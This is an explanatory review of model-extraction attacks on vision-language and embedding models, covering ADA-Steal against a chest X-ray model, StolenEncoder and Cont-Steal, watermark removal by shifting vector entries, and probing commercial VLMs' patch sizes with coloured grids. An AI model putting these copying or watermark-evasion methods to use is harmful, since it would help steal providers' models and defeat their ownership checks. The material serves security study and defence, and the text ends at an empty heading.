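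**The attacker writes more varied reports.** A public language model, Zephyr-7B, writes normal and abnormal descriptions of the airway, lungs, heart, diaphragm and other parts of a chest X-ray without receiving an image. The attacker combines these descriptions into a new report Ȳ, using an abnormal description with 80% probability, a normal one with 10%, and otherwise wording from the copy's own report. The copy never trains on these invented reports, which serve only as targets for the next step. Shen and colleagues say that the attacker needs no medical expertise, which is nearly true, but their prompt to Zephyr lists the parts of the chest that a report should cover.

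**Alter the photographs.** The attacker now wants a small change δ to the photograph that would make the victim write something like Ȳ. The full objective is to choose the copy's weights and the changes so as to minimise

(1/|D|) Σ [L(M′(X), Y*) + L(M(X + δ), Ȳ)]

where D is the transfer set. Minimising the second term directly requires gradients from the victim, which the attacker can't get, so the copy takes the victim's place. The paper gives this formula for the change:

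δ = ε · sign(∇_X L(M′(X), Ȳ))

The gradient ∇_X shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. Taking only the sign changes every value by the same amount, ε. The formula as printed changes each value in the direction that raises the loss, which makes Ȳ less likely, so the stated objective needs a minus sign in front of ε. The omission may be a misprint. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the changes steered the copy away from the chosen findings, and the extra variety came from disturbing the photographs.

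The attacker sends the altered photographs to the victim and trains the copy on the reports the victim returns. The photographs are useful even if the victim doesn't write Ȳ, as long as its reports become more varied. In one of the paper's examples, the victim reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes after receiving an altered photograph of a mushroom.

The changes don't have to be subtle, because they don't need to fool a person. Shen and colleagues normally set ε to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that shifts each one by 51 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

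### The experiment

The victim was CheXagent, a VLM with about eight billion parameters that specialises in chest X-rays. The attack started with 500 photographs from CIFAR-100, a public collection of small images of animals, vehicles and other everyday subjects. Three rounds brought the total to 1,500 queries. These would cost $15 at the one cent per image estimated earlier for a commercial VLM.

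Shen and colleagues trained two copies. One started from IDEFICS, a general-purpose VLM with nine billion parameters. The other, CheXagent*, started from the victim model, with its medically trained language model replaced by the public Mistral-7B. CheXagent* kept the victim's vision encoder, which an attacker with only black-box access wouldn't have, so IDEFICS is the fairer test.

As a baseline, the researchers trained each copy on the victim's answers to unaltered photographs, following Orekondy and colleagues' Knockoff method. They tested the copies on real X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR (3,858 test images) and IU X-ray (590). CheXagent's training data included images from MIMIC-CXR.

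One of the measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, not necessarily side by side. Suppose the radiologist wrote "The heart is enlarged. No pleural effusion" and the model wrote "The heart is normal. No pleural effusion". Six of the seven words match in order, so the score is about 86%, even though the model missed the only abnormality. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) notes that measures of word overlap don't capture whether a report is factually complete or consistent.

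RadGraph, a more medical metric, extracts clinical terms and the relations between them from both reports and scores how well they match. According to *RadAgents* (2025), it matches terms literally and accounts for whether the report affirms or denies each one.

| Model | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, IU X-ray | RadGraph, IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (CheXagent) | 26.5 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 26.1 |
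| IDEFICS before copying | 14.6 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS, Knockoff | 20.2 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS, ADA-Steal | 23.2 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 19.4 |
| CheXagent* before copying | 10.5 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| CheXagent*, Knockoff | 23.2 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 22.0 |
| CheXagent*, ADA-Steal | 24.7 | 18.7 | 26.6 | 25.8 |

ADA-Steal scored higher than Knockoff on every reported measure. On MIMIC-CXR, the IDEFICS copy reached 88% of the victim's ROUGE-L score and 75% of its RadGraph score. But most of the improvement came from ordinary copying with unaltered photographs, which raised IDEFICS's RadGraph score from 0.7 to 12.5. Altering the photographs added another 3.1 points.

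These scores compare each model's reports with radiologists' reports, so they measure accuracy. The paper doesn't report fidelity.

Comparing a copy's score with the victim's can be misleading, as a second victim shows. Shen and colleagues also attacked Med-Flamingo, another medical VLM, which scored only 12.8 on ROUGE-L. The ADA-Steal copy scored 17.2, and they report that it surpassed the victim, but IDEFICS had already scored 14.6 before any copying. On RadGraph, the copy scored lower than the victim, 1.2 against 2.7.

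### Which parts of the method matter

Shen and colleagues also ran the attack without the reports from Zephyr, so it altered the photographs without varied targets. This version still beat Knockoff. Adding Zephyr's reports improved the results, and using reports from GPT-4 instead improved them further. They also varied the size of the change to the photographs, using values of ε from 0.05 to 0.3. As ε increased, scores generally rose and then fell, with good results between 0.05 and 0.2.

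They then varied the starting images, with IDEFICS as the copy and ε fixed at 0.05. Copying failed when these images were random noise. The copy's RadGraph score on MIMIC-CXR was 0.0, and its ROUGE-L score was 7.0, half of what IDEFICS scored before copying. Noise images differ greatly from one another, so the failure shows that query images must draw useful reports from the victim as well as be varied.

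The results with real X-rays are harder to explain. Starting from photographs gave a RadGraph score of 14.1, and replacing a tenth of them with X-rays raised it to 15.5. With half X-rays the score fell to 10.2, and with X-rays alone to 7.9. Shen and colleagues had expected X-rays to give the best score an attacker could reach. They suggest that the alterations distort real X-rays and make them less like the images the victim normally receives. That is plausible, but an attacker who had X-rays could send them unaltered, and the comparison includes no copy trained only on answers to unaltered X-rays. It therefore doesn't show that photographs are better queries.

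### Did the copy learn to diagnose?

The appendix reports scores from CheXbert, a classifier that reads a report and labels it for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. The score for each is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's positive findings that are right) with recall R (the share of actual cases that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Shen and colleagues ran CheXbert on the reports that the victim and the copies generated for MIMIC-CXR. For comparison, they also ran it on meaningless texts, including "The" repeated to the length of each real report. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

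| Finding | Cases | Victim | Knockoff | ADA-Steal | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 1,124 | 14.8 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1,596 | 65.4 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| Lung opacity | 1,417 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lung lesion | 285 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Edema | 893 | 55.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Consolidation | 367 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
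| Pneumonia | 503 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 1,214 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Pneumothorax | 100 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 1,373 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Other pleural finding | 184 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fracture | 236 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Support devices | 1,332 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0.3 | 51.3 |
| No finding | 236 | 23.7 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
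| **Macro average, as printed** | | **28.6** | **4.5** | **7.9** | **4.7** |
| **Weighted by number of cases** | | **39.3** | **6.6** | **5.6** | **6.9** |

The macro average gives each of the 14 rows equal weight. ADA-Steal's is printed as 7.9, which is almost certainly a mistake, because its 14 scores add up to 54.7 and so average 3.9. The same calculation reproduces the printed macro averages for the other columns, and ADA-Steal's 14 scores also reproduce its printed weighted average of 5.6. With the corrected average, ADA-Steal falls below both Knockoff and "The", whereas the printed figure puts it ahead of them, though far behind the victim.

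Shen and colleagues left CheXbert out of their main results because they consider it unreliable on texts unlike those it was built for. The score for "The" supports their view, because CheXbert appears to have labelled nearly every one of those texts as mentioning a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. If it had labelled all 3,858 that way, its F1 would be exactly 51.3%, given that 1,332 of the real reports mention one.

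This shows that a meaningless text can score too high, but it doesn't explain why the copies' reports, which use radiologists' vocabulary, scored so low. CheXbert is a standard way to assess generated reports, and recent work such as *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) still uses it with the same number of observations. The victim's scores also look sensible, since they are high for large, common findings and low for fractures.

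ADA-Steal's scores for enlarged hearts and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) are the best evidence that it copied any diagnostic ability, but a model could match both without using the X-ray. Knockoff scored 7.0 and 0.0 on these findings. About 41% of the test reports mention an enlarged heart, so a model that mentioned it in a random 12% of its reports would have a precision of 41% and a recall of 12%, for an F1 of 18.6%. Mentioning effusion in a random 14% would give 20.1%. A simple way to check whether the copy uses the images would be to shuffle its reports among the patients. If the scores stayed the same, the copy would be ignoring the images.

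The RadGraph scores don't support the claim either. The Knockoff copy got 60% of the victim's RadGraph score even though it detected almost nothing by CheXbert's measure. One likely reason is that many real reports rule out the same few problems, so a copy that always writes "no pneumothorax" will often match them. On this evidence, the copy mainly learned how radiology reports are written. *When Background Matters* (2026), a later study of attacks on medical VLMs, makes the stronger claim that ADA-Steal shows medical models "can be replicated" with natural images.

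### Generating the missing images

An attacker can also use an image generator to make pictures that resemble the victim's training data. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this against image classifiers that return only a label. Its attacker has one real image for each label but doesn't know what the labels mean.

Stealix starts with the real image and searches for a prompt whose CLIP embedding is close to that of the image. It gives the prompt to Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and sends ten of the resulting pictures to the victim. The prompt's score is the share of these pictures that the victim gives the intended label. Stealix then makes the next prompt closer to the pictures that got the label and further from those that didn't. A genetic algorithm combines the image sets that produced the best-scoring prompts and repeats the process.

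In one case, the real image for the label "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt produced pictures of dogs, and the victim labelled none of them "person". Stealix used one of these pictures as a negative example, and the victim labelled all the pictures from the next prompt "person".

The gain was large for satellite images of land use. With 500 queries per label, the Stealix copy was 65.9% accurate, compared with 40.1% for a Knockoff copy that used unrelated photographs. The victim reached 98.2%, and a copy trained on the victim's answers to its own training images reached 95.6%. Stealix therefore closed less than half of the gap between Knockoff and the copy made with the real training images.

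Medical images were harder. On microscope images of tissue, where the task is to tell tumours from benign tissue, Knockoff scored 50.0%, no better than chance, and Stealix scored 62.2%. But a much simpler method, which gave the generator the label's name and the same real image, scored 61.8%. On photographs of the retina, Stealix scored 58.0% and Knockoff 56.1%. Zhuang and colleagues say that the generator struggled to produce anything resembling a retina, and a better prompt can't supply knowledge that the generator lacks.

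An attacker without the victim's data can sometimes find related medical images. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, used such images to attack classifiers for gallbladder cancer and COVID-19. They also trained the copies on images they hadn't sent to the victim, so they needed fewer queries.

### Copying a small add-on

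Many developers build a specialist model by adding a small number of weights to a public one. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With rank 4, B and A have 6,144 in total, about 1% as many. A copier who starts from the same public model has to learn only the effect of the added weights.

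*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that uses generated pictures to copy vision transformers trained to classify images of birds, flowers, food, rooms and general objects. The attacker knows the names of the labels. A language model turns each name into detailed descriptions, and an image generator turns those into pictures. One version uses fewer queries by sending the victim model only the pictures for which the copy's prediction is uncertain or differs from the intended label.

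The best copy was on rooms, where it reached 96.6% of the victim's accuracy with 10,000 queries and the same public starting model as the victim. The paper's abstract says this figure holds even when the starting models differ, but the results don't support that. With a different starting model, the best figure was 76.1%, also on rooms, and the figure for birds was 56.9%. An owner who adapts a public model would therefore be wise not to disclose which one.

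### Choosing questions for a text model

An attacker copying a text-only model can write new queries without collecting or generating images. In *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues start with general prompts and pick out the specialist terms in the answers. For each term, such as "anaphylaxis", they ask for its definition, its types, its function and what it is part of. Their method then chooses the question for which the copy's answer has the highest perplexity, meaning the copy gave its words the lowest probabilities on average. If the copy's answer differs too much from the victim's, the method asks the victim to explain the copy's mistake.

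With 500 queries, Li and colleagues' method raised a Llama model with eight billion parameters from 49.0% to 62.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Training on answers to 500 ordinary medical questions, without careful selection, reached 58.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the selection. With 150 queries, their method reached 59.5%. Li and colleagues say this already beat both rival methods at their full budgets, but one of those methods, EvoKD, scored 60.5% in their own results.

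Li and colleagues present the method as a way to copy specialist models without knowing their field in advance, but the victim named in their results is ChatGPT-4.1, a general-purpose model that scored 75.5% on the same exam. The experiment shows that a few hundred questions can transfer some medical knowledge from a general model to a smaller one. It doesn't test the harder task of working out what an unfamiliar specialist model knows.

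## Copying models that turn images and text into vectors

Someone can copy a model that returns vectors instead of text by sending it photographs and training another model to return the same vectors. The best-documented attempts date from 2022 and 2023, and most copied only the half of the model that handles images.

### How much one vector gives away

In one version of CLIP, the image encoder returns 1,024 numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up 4,096 bytes, about six times the maximum a 300-token reply could hold. The copy can also be trained to match each number directly, which a written caption doesn't allow. If the victim returns 0.31 in one position and the copy returns 0.25, training can raise the copy's number.

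In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much a copier gains when an interface returns vectors instead of only labels. Their victim was a small image encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier on top. When the copier had only pictures of house numbers to send, a copy trained on the victim's labels matched the victim's classifications on 19.2% of test images, and a copy trained on its vectors matched them on 50.7%. With the victim's own training images, the figures were 71.2% and 78.5%. Nobody seems to have compared vectors with written answers in the same way.

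A copier can succeed even when the victim model rounds its vectors. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested this by rounding every number in a similar victim's vectors to one decimal place. A classifier built on the rounded vectors recognised 72.9% of traffic signs, down from 80.7% without rounding, while one built on the copy recognised 77.1%. Rounding hurt paying customers more than the copier, probably because the copy returned its own vectors unrounded.

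### Matching the vectors

The simplest training loss is the average squared distance between the two models' vectors:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖M′(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ)‖²

where M is the victim and M′ the copy. With only a few thousand images this works badly, because the copy can fit those images without learning to handle new ones. The usual remedy is to train on altered versions of each image as well, such as flipped or recoloured ones. But a copier who wants the victim's vector for every altered version has to pay for each. With 2,500 images and 100 passes through them, each with new alterations, that makes 2,500 × 101 = 252,500 queries.

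Liu and colleagues found a way around this cost. Encoders of this kind learn to give an image and its altered versions nearly the same vector, so StolenEncoder reuses the victim's vector for the original image:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [d(M(xᵢ), M′(xᵢ)) + λ d(M(xᵢ), M′(A(xᵢ)))]

Here A randomly alters an image, d is the distance between two vectors, and λ is the weight given to the altered images, normally 20. The table shows how well traffic-sign classifiers performed when Liu and colleagues built them on different encoders. The victim was again an encoder trained on CIFAR-10.

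| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | | 80.7% |
| Trained on the copier's 2,500 images without the victim | 0 | 71.4% |
| Copy, original images only | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| Copy, with a query for every altered image | 252,500 | 79.1% |
| Copy, StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.2% |

Plain matching of the victim model's outputs did worse than training an encoder without querying the victim at all. StolenEncoder performed nearly as well as the victim, but the encoder trained without queries was only eight points behind.

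These scores measure accuracy, so the copies could still differ a lot from the victim. On pictures of house numbers, a StolenEncoder copy scored 77.0% and the victim 59.6%, which means they disagreed on at least 17% of the pictures.

### Pushing other images away

Sha and colleagues' method, Cont-Steal, uses a contrastive loss similar to the one that trained CLIP. For a batch of N images, let tᵢ be the victim's vector for image i and sᵢ the copy's. The loss for that image is

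ℓᵢ = −log [e^(cos(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / (Σₖ e^(cos(sᵢ, tₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ e^(cos(sᵢ, sₖ)/τ))]

The loss falls as sᵢ gets closer to tᵢ and rises as sᵢ gets closer to the victim's or the copy's vectors for other images. The constant τ controls how much the nearest of these vectors count. Cont-Steal also alters every image, giving the victim and the copy different versions.

Suppose the victim's vectors are (1, 0) for a dog, (0.6, 0.8) for a wolf and (−1, 0) for a lorry. The copy already gives the wolf and the lorry the same vectors as the victim does, and τ is 1. The table compares three vectors that the copy might give the dog.

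| Copy's vector for the dog | Squared distance from the victim's | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28), towards the wolf | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| (0.96, −0.28), away from the wolf | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| (1, 0), exact match | 0 | 0.96 |

The matching loss is the same for both errors, although only the first makes dogs harder to tell from wolves. The contrastive loss differs between the two errors. It is lower for the second error than for an exact match, so training with it can move the copy's vectors slightly away from the victim's to keep different images apart.

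Sha and colleagues compared the methods on a victim trained on CIFAR-10, querying it with photographs from another dataset, STL10. Plain matching reached 49.9% agreement with the victim, StolenEncoder 76.6% and Cont-Steal 82.9%. Training on altered images, without a contrastive loss, was therefore enough to get most of the improvement.

They put the cost of copying one such encoder at $11.83, including $10 for 10,000 queries, compared with $58.68 for training it from scratch. But their published algorithm alters the images anew in every pass and sends the altered versions to the victim. With 10,000 images and 100 passes, that would take a million queries and cost $1,000, far more than training from scratch. Reusing saved vectors, as StolenEncoder does, would avoid these repeated queries.

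### Tests on CLIP and a commercial service

Liu and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder using 113,000 photographs, less than 0.03% of the number OpenAI used to train it. Training the copy took 53.9 hours on one graphics processor, while OpenAI used 592 processors for 432 hours. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on CLIP at recognizing handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Liu and colleagues did not report results here for the baseline that did so well in the smaller experiment, an encoder trained on the same photographs without using the model being copied.

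They also copied an encoder that the company Clarifai sold access to, without knowing its architecture or training data. This took 5,000 queries, which cost $16. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 95% as accurate as those built on the original. Building and testing the same classifiers through Clarifai's service cost $931.60, so an ordinary customer could have saved money by copying the encoder first.

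Sha and colleagues measured agreement with CLIP by training a simple classifier on each encoder's vectors for CIFAR-10 and counting how often the two classifiers gave the same answer.

| Images sent to CLIP | Agreement, plain matching | Agreement, Cont-Steal |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 88.9% |
| STL10 (everyday photographs) | 55.0% | 90.5% |
| House numbers | 57.8% | 89.3% |
| Clothing | 46.5% | 59.8% |

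The classifier built on CLIP labelled 90.3% of the pictures correctly, so a model that labelled every picture correctly would agree with it on 90.3% of them. Agreement near that level shows that the copy is good at the task, but not that it repeats CLIP's mistakes.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have copied a current image-text encoder such as SigLIP 2. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) uses the most similar models, including commercial embedding models from Google and Cohere, but it studies what the vectors reveal about the images. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) copied small encoders that handle only images, in a setting where the owner alters the vectors to hinder copying. The attacker applies likely alterations to their own encoders and trains a network to undo them. When the owner added noise, this raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a copy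 made with the StolenEncoder method from 62.3% to 78.6%.

### The missing text half

CLIP can sort images by the nearest caption, which is called zero-shot labelling because it needs no labelled examples. This requires both the image encoder and the text encoder, and a copy of the image encoder alone doesn't produce vectors for the captions.

The tests above avoid this problem by training a new classifier on thousands of labelled images, and that classifier can adapt to vectors that point in the wrong direction. Suppose a copy rotates all the vectors in the dog, wolf and lorry example by 90 degrees. The angles between them stay the same, so a newly trained classifier works as well as before. But the dog's vector is now (0, 1). If the victim's vector for "a photo of a dog" is (1, 0), the similarity between the picture and its caption drops from 1 to 0. Both losses keep a real copy much closer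 to the victim than that, but smaller errors could still change which caption is nearest.

A copier with a fixed list of labels can query the victim once for each label's text vector and store the results. A search engine has to handle new phrases, so it needs a text encoder whose vectors line up with those of the copied image encoder. A text encoder from an unrelated model won't line up, but the copier can train one by sending captions to the victim and matching the vectors it returns, just as with images. The copied image encoder is also useful on its own. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder.

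Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service*, copied CLIP's image and text encoders to test a watermark. They started from OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, and trained it to match the victim's vectors on three million captioned images. After they reversed the watermark, the copy's vectors had an average cosine of 0.998 with the victim's, an angle of about 3.5 degrees. This is the best evidence that a copier can reproduce an entire image-text encoder, but their copy started from a model with the victim's architecture, and they don't report how well it labels or retrieves images. At the price Clarifai charged in 2022, vectors for three million images would cost $9,600.

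### A watermark in the vectors

A watermark for an embedding service has to change the vectors, rather than the choice of words as in a text watermark, and it has to affect the answers a copier collects. Sha and colleagues watermarked a victim model by training it to misclassify any image with a certain pattern on it. This worked on 99.8% of such images in the victim but only 13.0% in the Cont-Steal copy, close to the 9.5% for an unmarked model, presumably because the copier never sent images with the pattern.

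Tang and colleagues' VLPMarker multiplies every image and text vector by a secret matrix W before returning it. If W is a rotation, then (Wa)·(Wb) = a·b for any vectors a and b. The numbers in each vector change, but the similarities between vectors don't, so the customer's searches give the same results.

VLPMarker also uses W to plant a set of false matches. Tang and colleagues paired each of 1,024 images with a caption that didn't fit it, then adjusted W to bring the mismatched vectors closer together. W can't be a pure rotation, because a rotation preserves all similarities. After each training step, the method pulls W back towards a rotation to limit the distortion of other similarities.

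The watermark barely affected the service. When Tang and colleagues searched a standard collection for the caption of a given image, the right one was among the first five results 91.1% of the time, with or without the watermark. An earlier watermark, which marks only the text vectors, cut that rate to 47.9%.

To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it images and captions and makes two checks:

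- **Rotation.** The owner applies the inverse of W to the suspect's vectors and compares them with its own unmarked vectors. The average cosine of 0.998 comes from this check.
- **False matches.** The owner checks whether the mismatched pairs are more similar in the suspect model than in its own unmarked model. In the copy, their average cosine was 0.116 higher. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was below 10⁻⁸.

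The check for false matches could lead to an accusation against an innocent company. An independently trained model might give higher similarities to all image-caption pairs, including the mismatched ones, and Tang and colleagues report no test on such a model. It would be safer to compare mismatched pairs from the secret set with other mismatched pairs in the same suspect model.

The paper's figures for false matches with VLPMarker also conflict. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the reported rise of 0.116 in cosine must reduce the squared distance by 0.232, but the paper reports a reduction of 0.007. Its figures for the two rival methods in the same test fit the formula, so at least one of the VLPMarker figures is probably wrong.

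### Removing it

A thief can defeat the rotation check by moving every number in each of the copy's vectors one place along and the last number to the front. Similarities between the copy's vectors stay the same, so the copy works as well as before, but applying the inverse of W no longer recovers the owner's vectors. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the false matches, which survive the shift. But the rise of 0.116 is well below 0.4, one of their thresholds for infringement, so only the p-value remains as evidence.

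An owner could try every possible shift, since a vector has only as many shifts as it has numbers. A thief could respond by using a secret rotation instead. The owner might then look for the rotation that best lines up the two sets of vectors, but would need to know, for comparison, how well vectors from independently trained models line up.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, found the same weakness in a text-embedding watermark that relies on a secret transformation. After the copier shifted the numbers in each embedding by 100 places, the p-value was above 0.7 on all four datasets, so the owner had no evidence of copying. Watermarks that rely on trigger words survived the shift, but failed on one dataset when the copier paraphrased the texts with GPT-4o-mini before sending them.

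Chen and colleagues' own method, GeoMark, picks a secret target vector and five small regions far from it. When a text's vector falls in one of these regions, the service moves it slightly towards the target. To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether it places texts from those regions closer to the target text than it places other texts. The mark survived paraphrasing, shifting the vectors and cutting them from 1,536 numbers to 1,024, with p-values below 0.002 throughout. The test did not falsely flag an unmarked copy on any of the four datasets.

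Chen and colleagues tested GeoMark only on text. In an image-text service, moving some vectors towards a target could pull image vectors away from the vectors of their captions. Applying the same rotation to both avoids this problem.

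## Recovering a hidden patch size and image-resizing rule

An attacker can also use queries to recover a VLM's private settings without training a copy. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) worked out the patch sizes and image-resizing rules of several commercial VLMs by asking the models to count the squares in coloured grids. They needed only the text of the replies.

### Why a model miscounts a grid

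The test image is a grid of N × N square cells, usually 6 × 6, with each cell D pixels wide. Each cell gets one of eight colours at random, and the prompt asks for the size of the grid. With many more colours, a model could work out the size by counting the different colours along one row, and with too few it tends to guess whatever the cell size.

Suppose the encoder uses patches 16 pixels wide and the cells are 48 pixels wide. The borders between cells fall at 48, 96, 144, 192 and 240 pixels. These are all multiples of 16, so every border runs between two patches, and each of the image's 324 patches contains a single colour. If the cells are 50 pixels wide instead, the borders fall inside patches, and the vectors for those patches can carry information about the border. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply when the cell width D is a multiple of the patch size P.

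The model still receives the colour of every patch, although the paper describes the borders as erased. Neighbouring cells have the same colour only one time in eight, so comparing neighbouring patches would reveal most of the borders. The drops in accuracy suggest that the models rely on edges inside patches and are bad at comparing neighbouring patches.

### Sweeping the cell size

The attacker first measures the model's accuracy at about 40 cell sizes. Hu and colleagues used 200 random grids per size and repeated the whole experiment six times. If a model processes images at or near their original size, which they call dynamic resolution, accuracy should dip at multiples of the patch size P. Claude 3.7's accuracy dipped at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which gives a patch size of 14. GPT-4.1-mini's dipped at 32, 48, 64 and 80, which gives 16.

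To avoid judging the curves by eye, they computed a statistic for each candidate period T:

t(T) = (ȳ₀ − ȳ₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)

Here ȳ₀, s₀² and n₀ are the mean, variance and number of the accuracies at cell sizes that are multiples of T, and ȳ₁, s₁² and n₁ are the same for all other sizes. A strongly negative t means that accuracy clearly dips at multiples of T. They then shuffled the accuracies among the cell sizes many times and counted how often a shuffle gave a t at least as low. For GPT-4.1-mini, a period of 16 gave t = −4.97 and a p-value of 0.0001. The next best period was 8, with a p-value of 0.01, which makes sense because every second multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 16.

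GPT-4o's curve had no regular dips, as one would expect from a model that resizes every image to a fixed S × S pixels. After resizing, a six-cell grid that fills the image always has cells S/6 pixels wide, so changing D doesn't change how the borders line up with the patches.

### Adding padding

The attacker can get around fixed resizing by placing the grid in the top-left corner of a larger blank canvas, L pixels wide. The model resizes the whole canvas by a factor of S/L, so each cell becomes D × S/L pixels wide. Borders fall between patches when this width is a multiple of P, so the dips return with a period of

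T = PL/S, which gives S/P = L/T

On a 448-pixel canvas, GPT-4o's accuracy dipped at 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels. The dips were 14 pixels apart, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. At that ratio, the dips should be 15, 16 and 17 pixels apart on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, which is what Hu and colleagues found.

The other canvases were needed to rule out a period of 21 pixels. On the 448-pixel canvas, periods of 14 and 21 both had a p-value of 0.0001, and 21 had the stronger statistic (−4.82 against −2.53). But a true period of 21 would become 22.5 on the 480-pixel canvas, where the dips came every 15 pixels. The evidence was weakest at 544 pixels, with a p-value of 0.01. Since there were several candidate periods, that p-value would mean little if 17 weren't already the period expected from the other canvases.

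### Choosing between resolutions

A ratio of 32 fits an internal resolution of 448 with 14-pixel patches, 480 with 15, 512 with 16 or 544 with 17. To choose between them, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about an image, then asked again after resizing it to each candidate resolution. At the correct resolution, the model doesn't need to resize the image again, so its answer should match the original one more often.

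For each pair of candidates, they counted the images on which only one of the two resized versions reproduced the original answer. If Y_a and Y_b are the two candidates' wins, the test statistic is

z = (Y_a − Y_b) / √(Y_a + Y_b)

A resolution of 512 won 320 comparisons against 448 and lost 109, with 771 ties. That gives z = 211/√429 = 10.2, far above the paper's threshold of about 3.1. It beat 480 and 544 just as clearly. (The paper reports z = 13.3 for the comparison with 544, but its counts of 413 and 125 give 12.4.) No comparison among the other three candidates gave a z above 1.2. Hu and colleagues concluded that S = 512, and therefore P = 512/32 = 16.

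Hu and colleagues didn't test a resolution of 1,024 with 32-pixel patches, which also has a ratio of 32, but OpenAI's customer guide, *Images and vision*, rules it out. According to the June 2026 version, the "low" detail setting, which they used for most of their GPT queries, gives the model a 512 × 512 version of the image. An attacker could therefore have looked up S and needed only the padded sweeps to find P.

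### Checking the inferences

| Model | Resizing inferred | Patch size inferred | Published information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Dynamic | 16 | Patches of 16 pixels |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Dynamic | 14 | Open model, configuration public |
| InternVL 3.5 30B | Fixed, 448 | 14 | Open model, resizes to 448 |
| GPT-4o | Fixed, 512 | 16 | 512 at low detail, no patch size |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Dynamic | 16 | Blocks of 32 pixels |
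| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | Dynamic | 14 | Blocks of 28 pixels |

The open models provide the best check on the method, because anyone can compare the results with the models' configurations. InternVL is particularly useful because padding alone couldn't distinguish it from GPT-4o. Both models had periods of 14 and 16 on padded canvases of 448 and 512 pixels. The consistency test correctly favoured 448 for InternVL.

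For Claude and GPT-4.1-mini, the published block sizes are exactly twice the inferred patch sizes. Anthropic's *Vision* describes each 28 × 28 block as one visual token, and OpenAI counts 32 × 32 blocks when it bills for images. These models probably combine four patches into one visual token, as Qwen3-VL does with its 16-pixel patches. The grid test on Qwen3-VL found 16 pixels, not 32. Claude's accuracy dips also fit 14-pixel patches better than 28-pixel ones. With 28-pixel patches, 42-pixel cells would hide only two of the five borders in each direction, yet accuracy still dipped at that cell size.

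OpenAI's guide may contain another hint about the patch size. In June 2026, it gave GPT-4.1-mini a limit of 1,536 patches per image at high detail. OpenAI later changed the limit to 6,144, exactly four times as many, with each side capped at 2,048 pixels. An image of that size contains at most 4,096 blocks of 32 pixels, so the new limit could matter only if it counted smaller patches, such as 16-pixel ones. But the factor of four may be a coincidence, because the guide applies the same limit to 32-pixel blocks for another model.

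The inference that Claude uses dynamic resolution is better supported. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude leaves images within its size limits at their original size and adds any padding at the bottom and right. The grid with 84-pixel cells is 504 pixels wide, well within those limits.

Hu and colleagues call these settings "security-relevant secrets", but providers now publish some of them. In October 2025, Anthropic told customers only that the number of tokens in an image was roughly its width times its height divided by 750. Its later guide gives the block size, 28 pixels, and code for calculating an image's exact size after resizing. Customers need this information when they ask Claude where something is in an image, because Claude gives coordinates for the resized version. Neither company has published the patch size inside its models' encoders.

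### Cost, and models that have moved on

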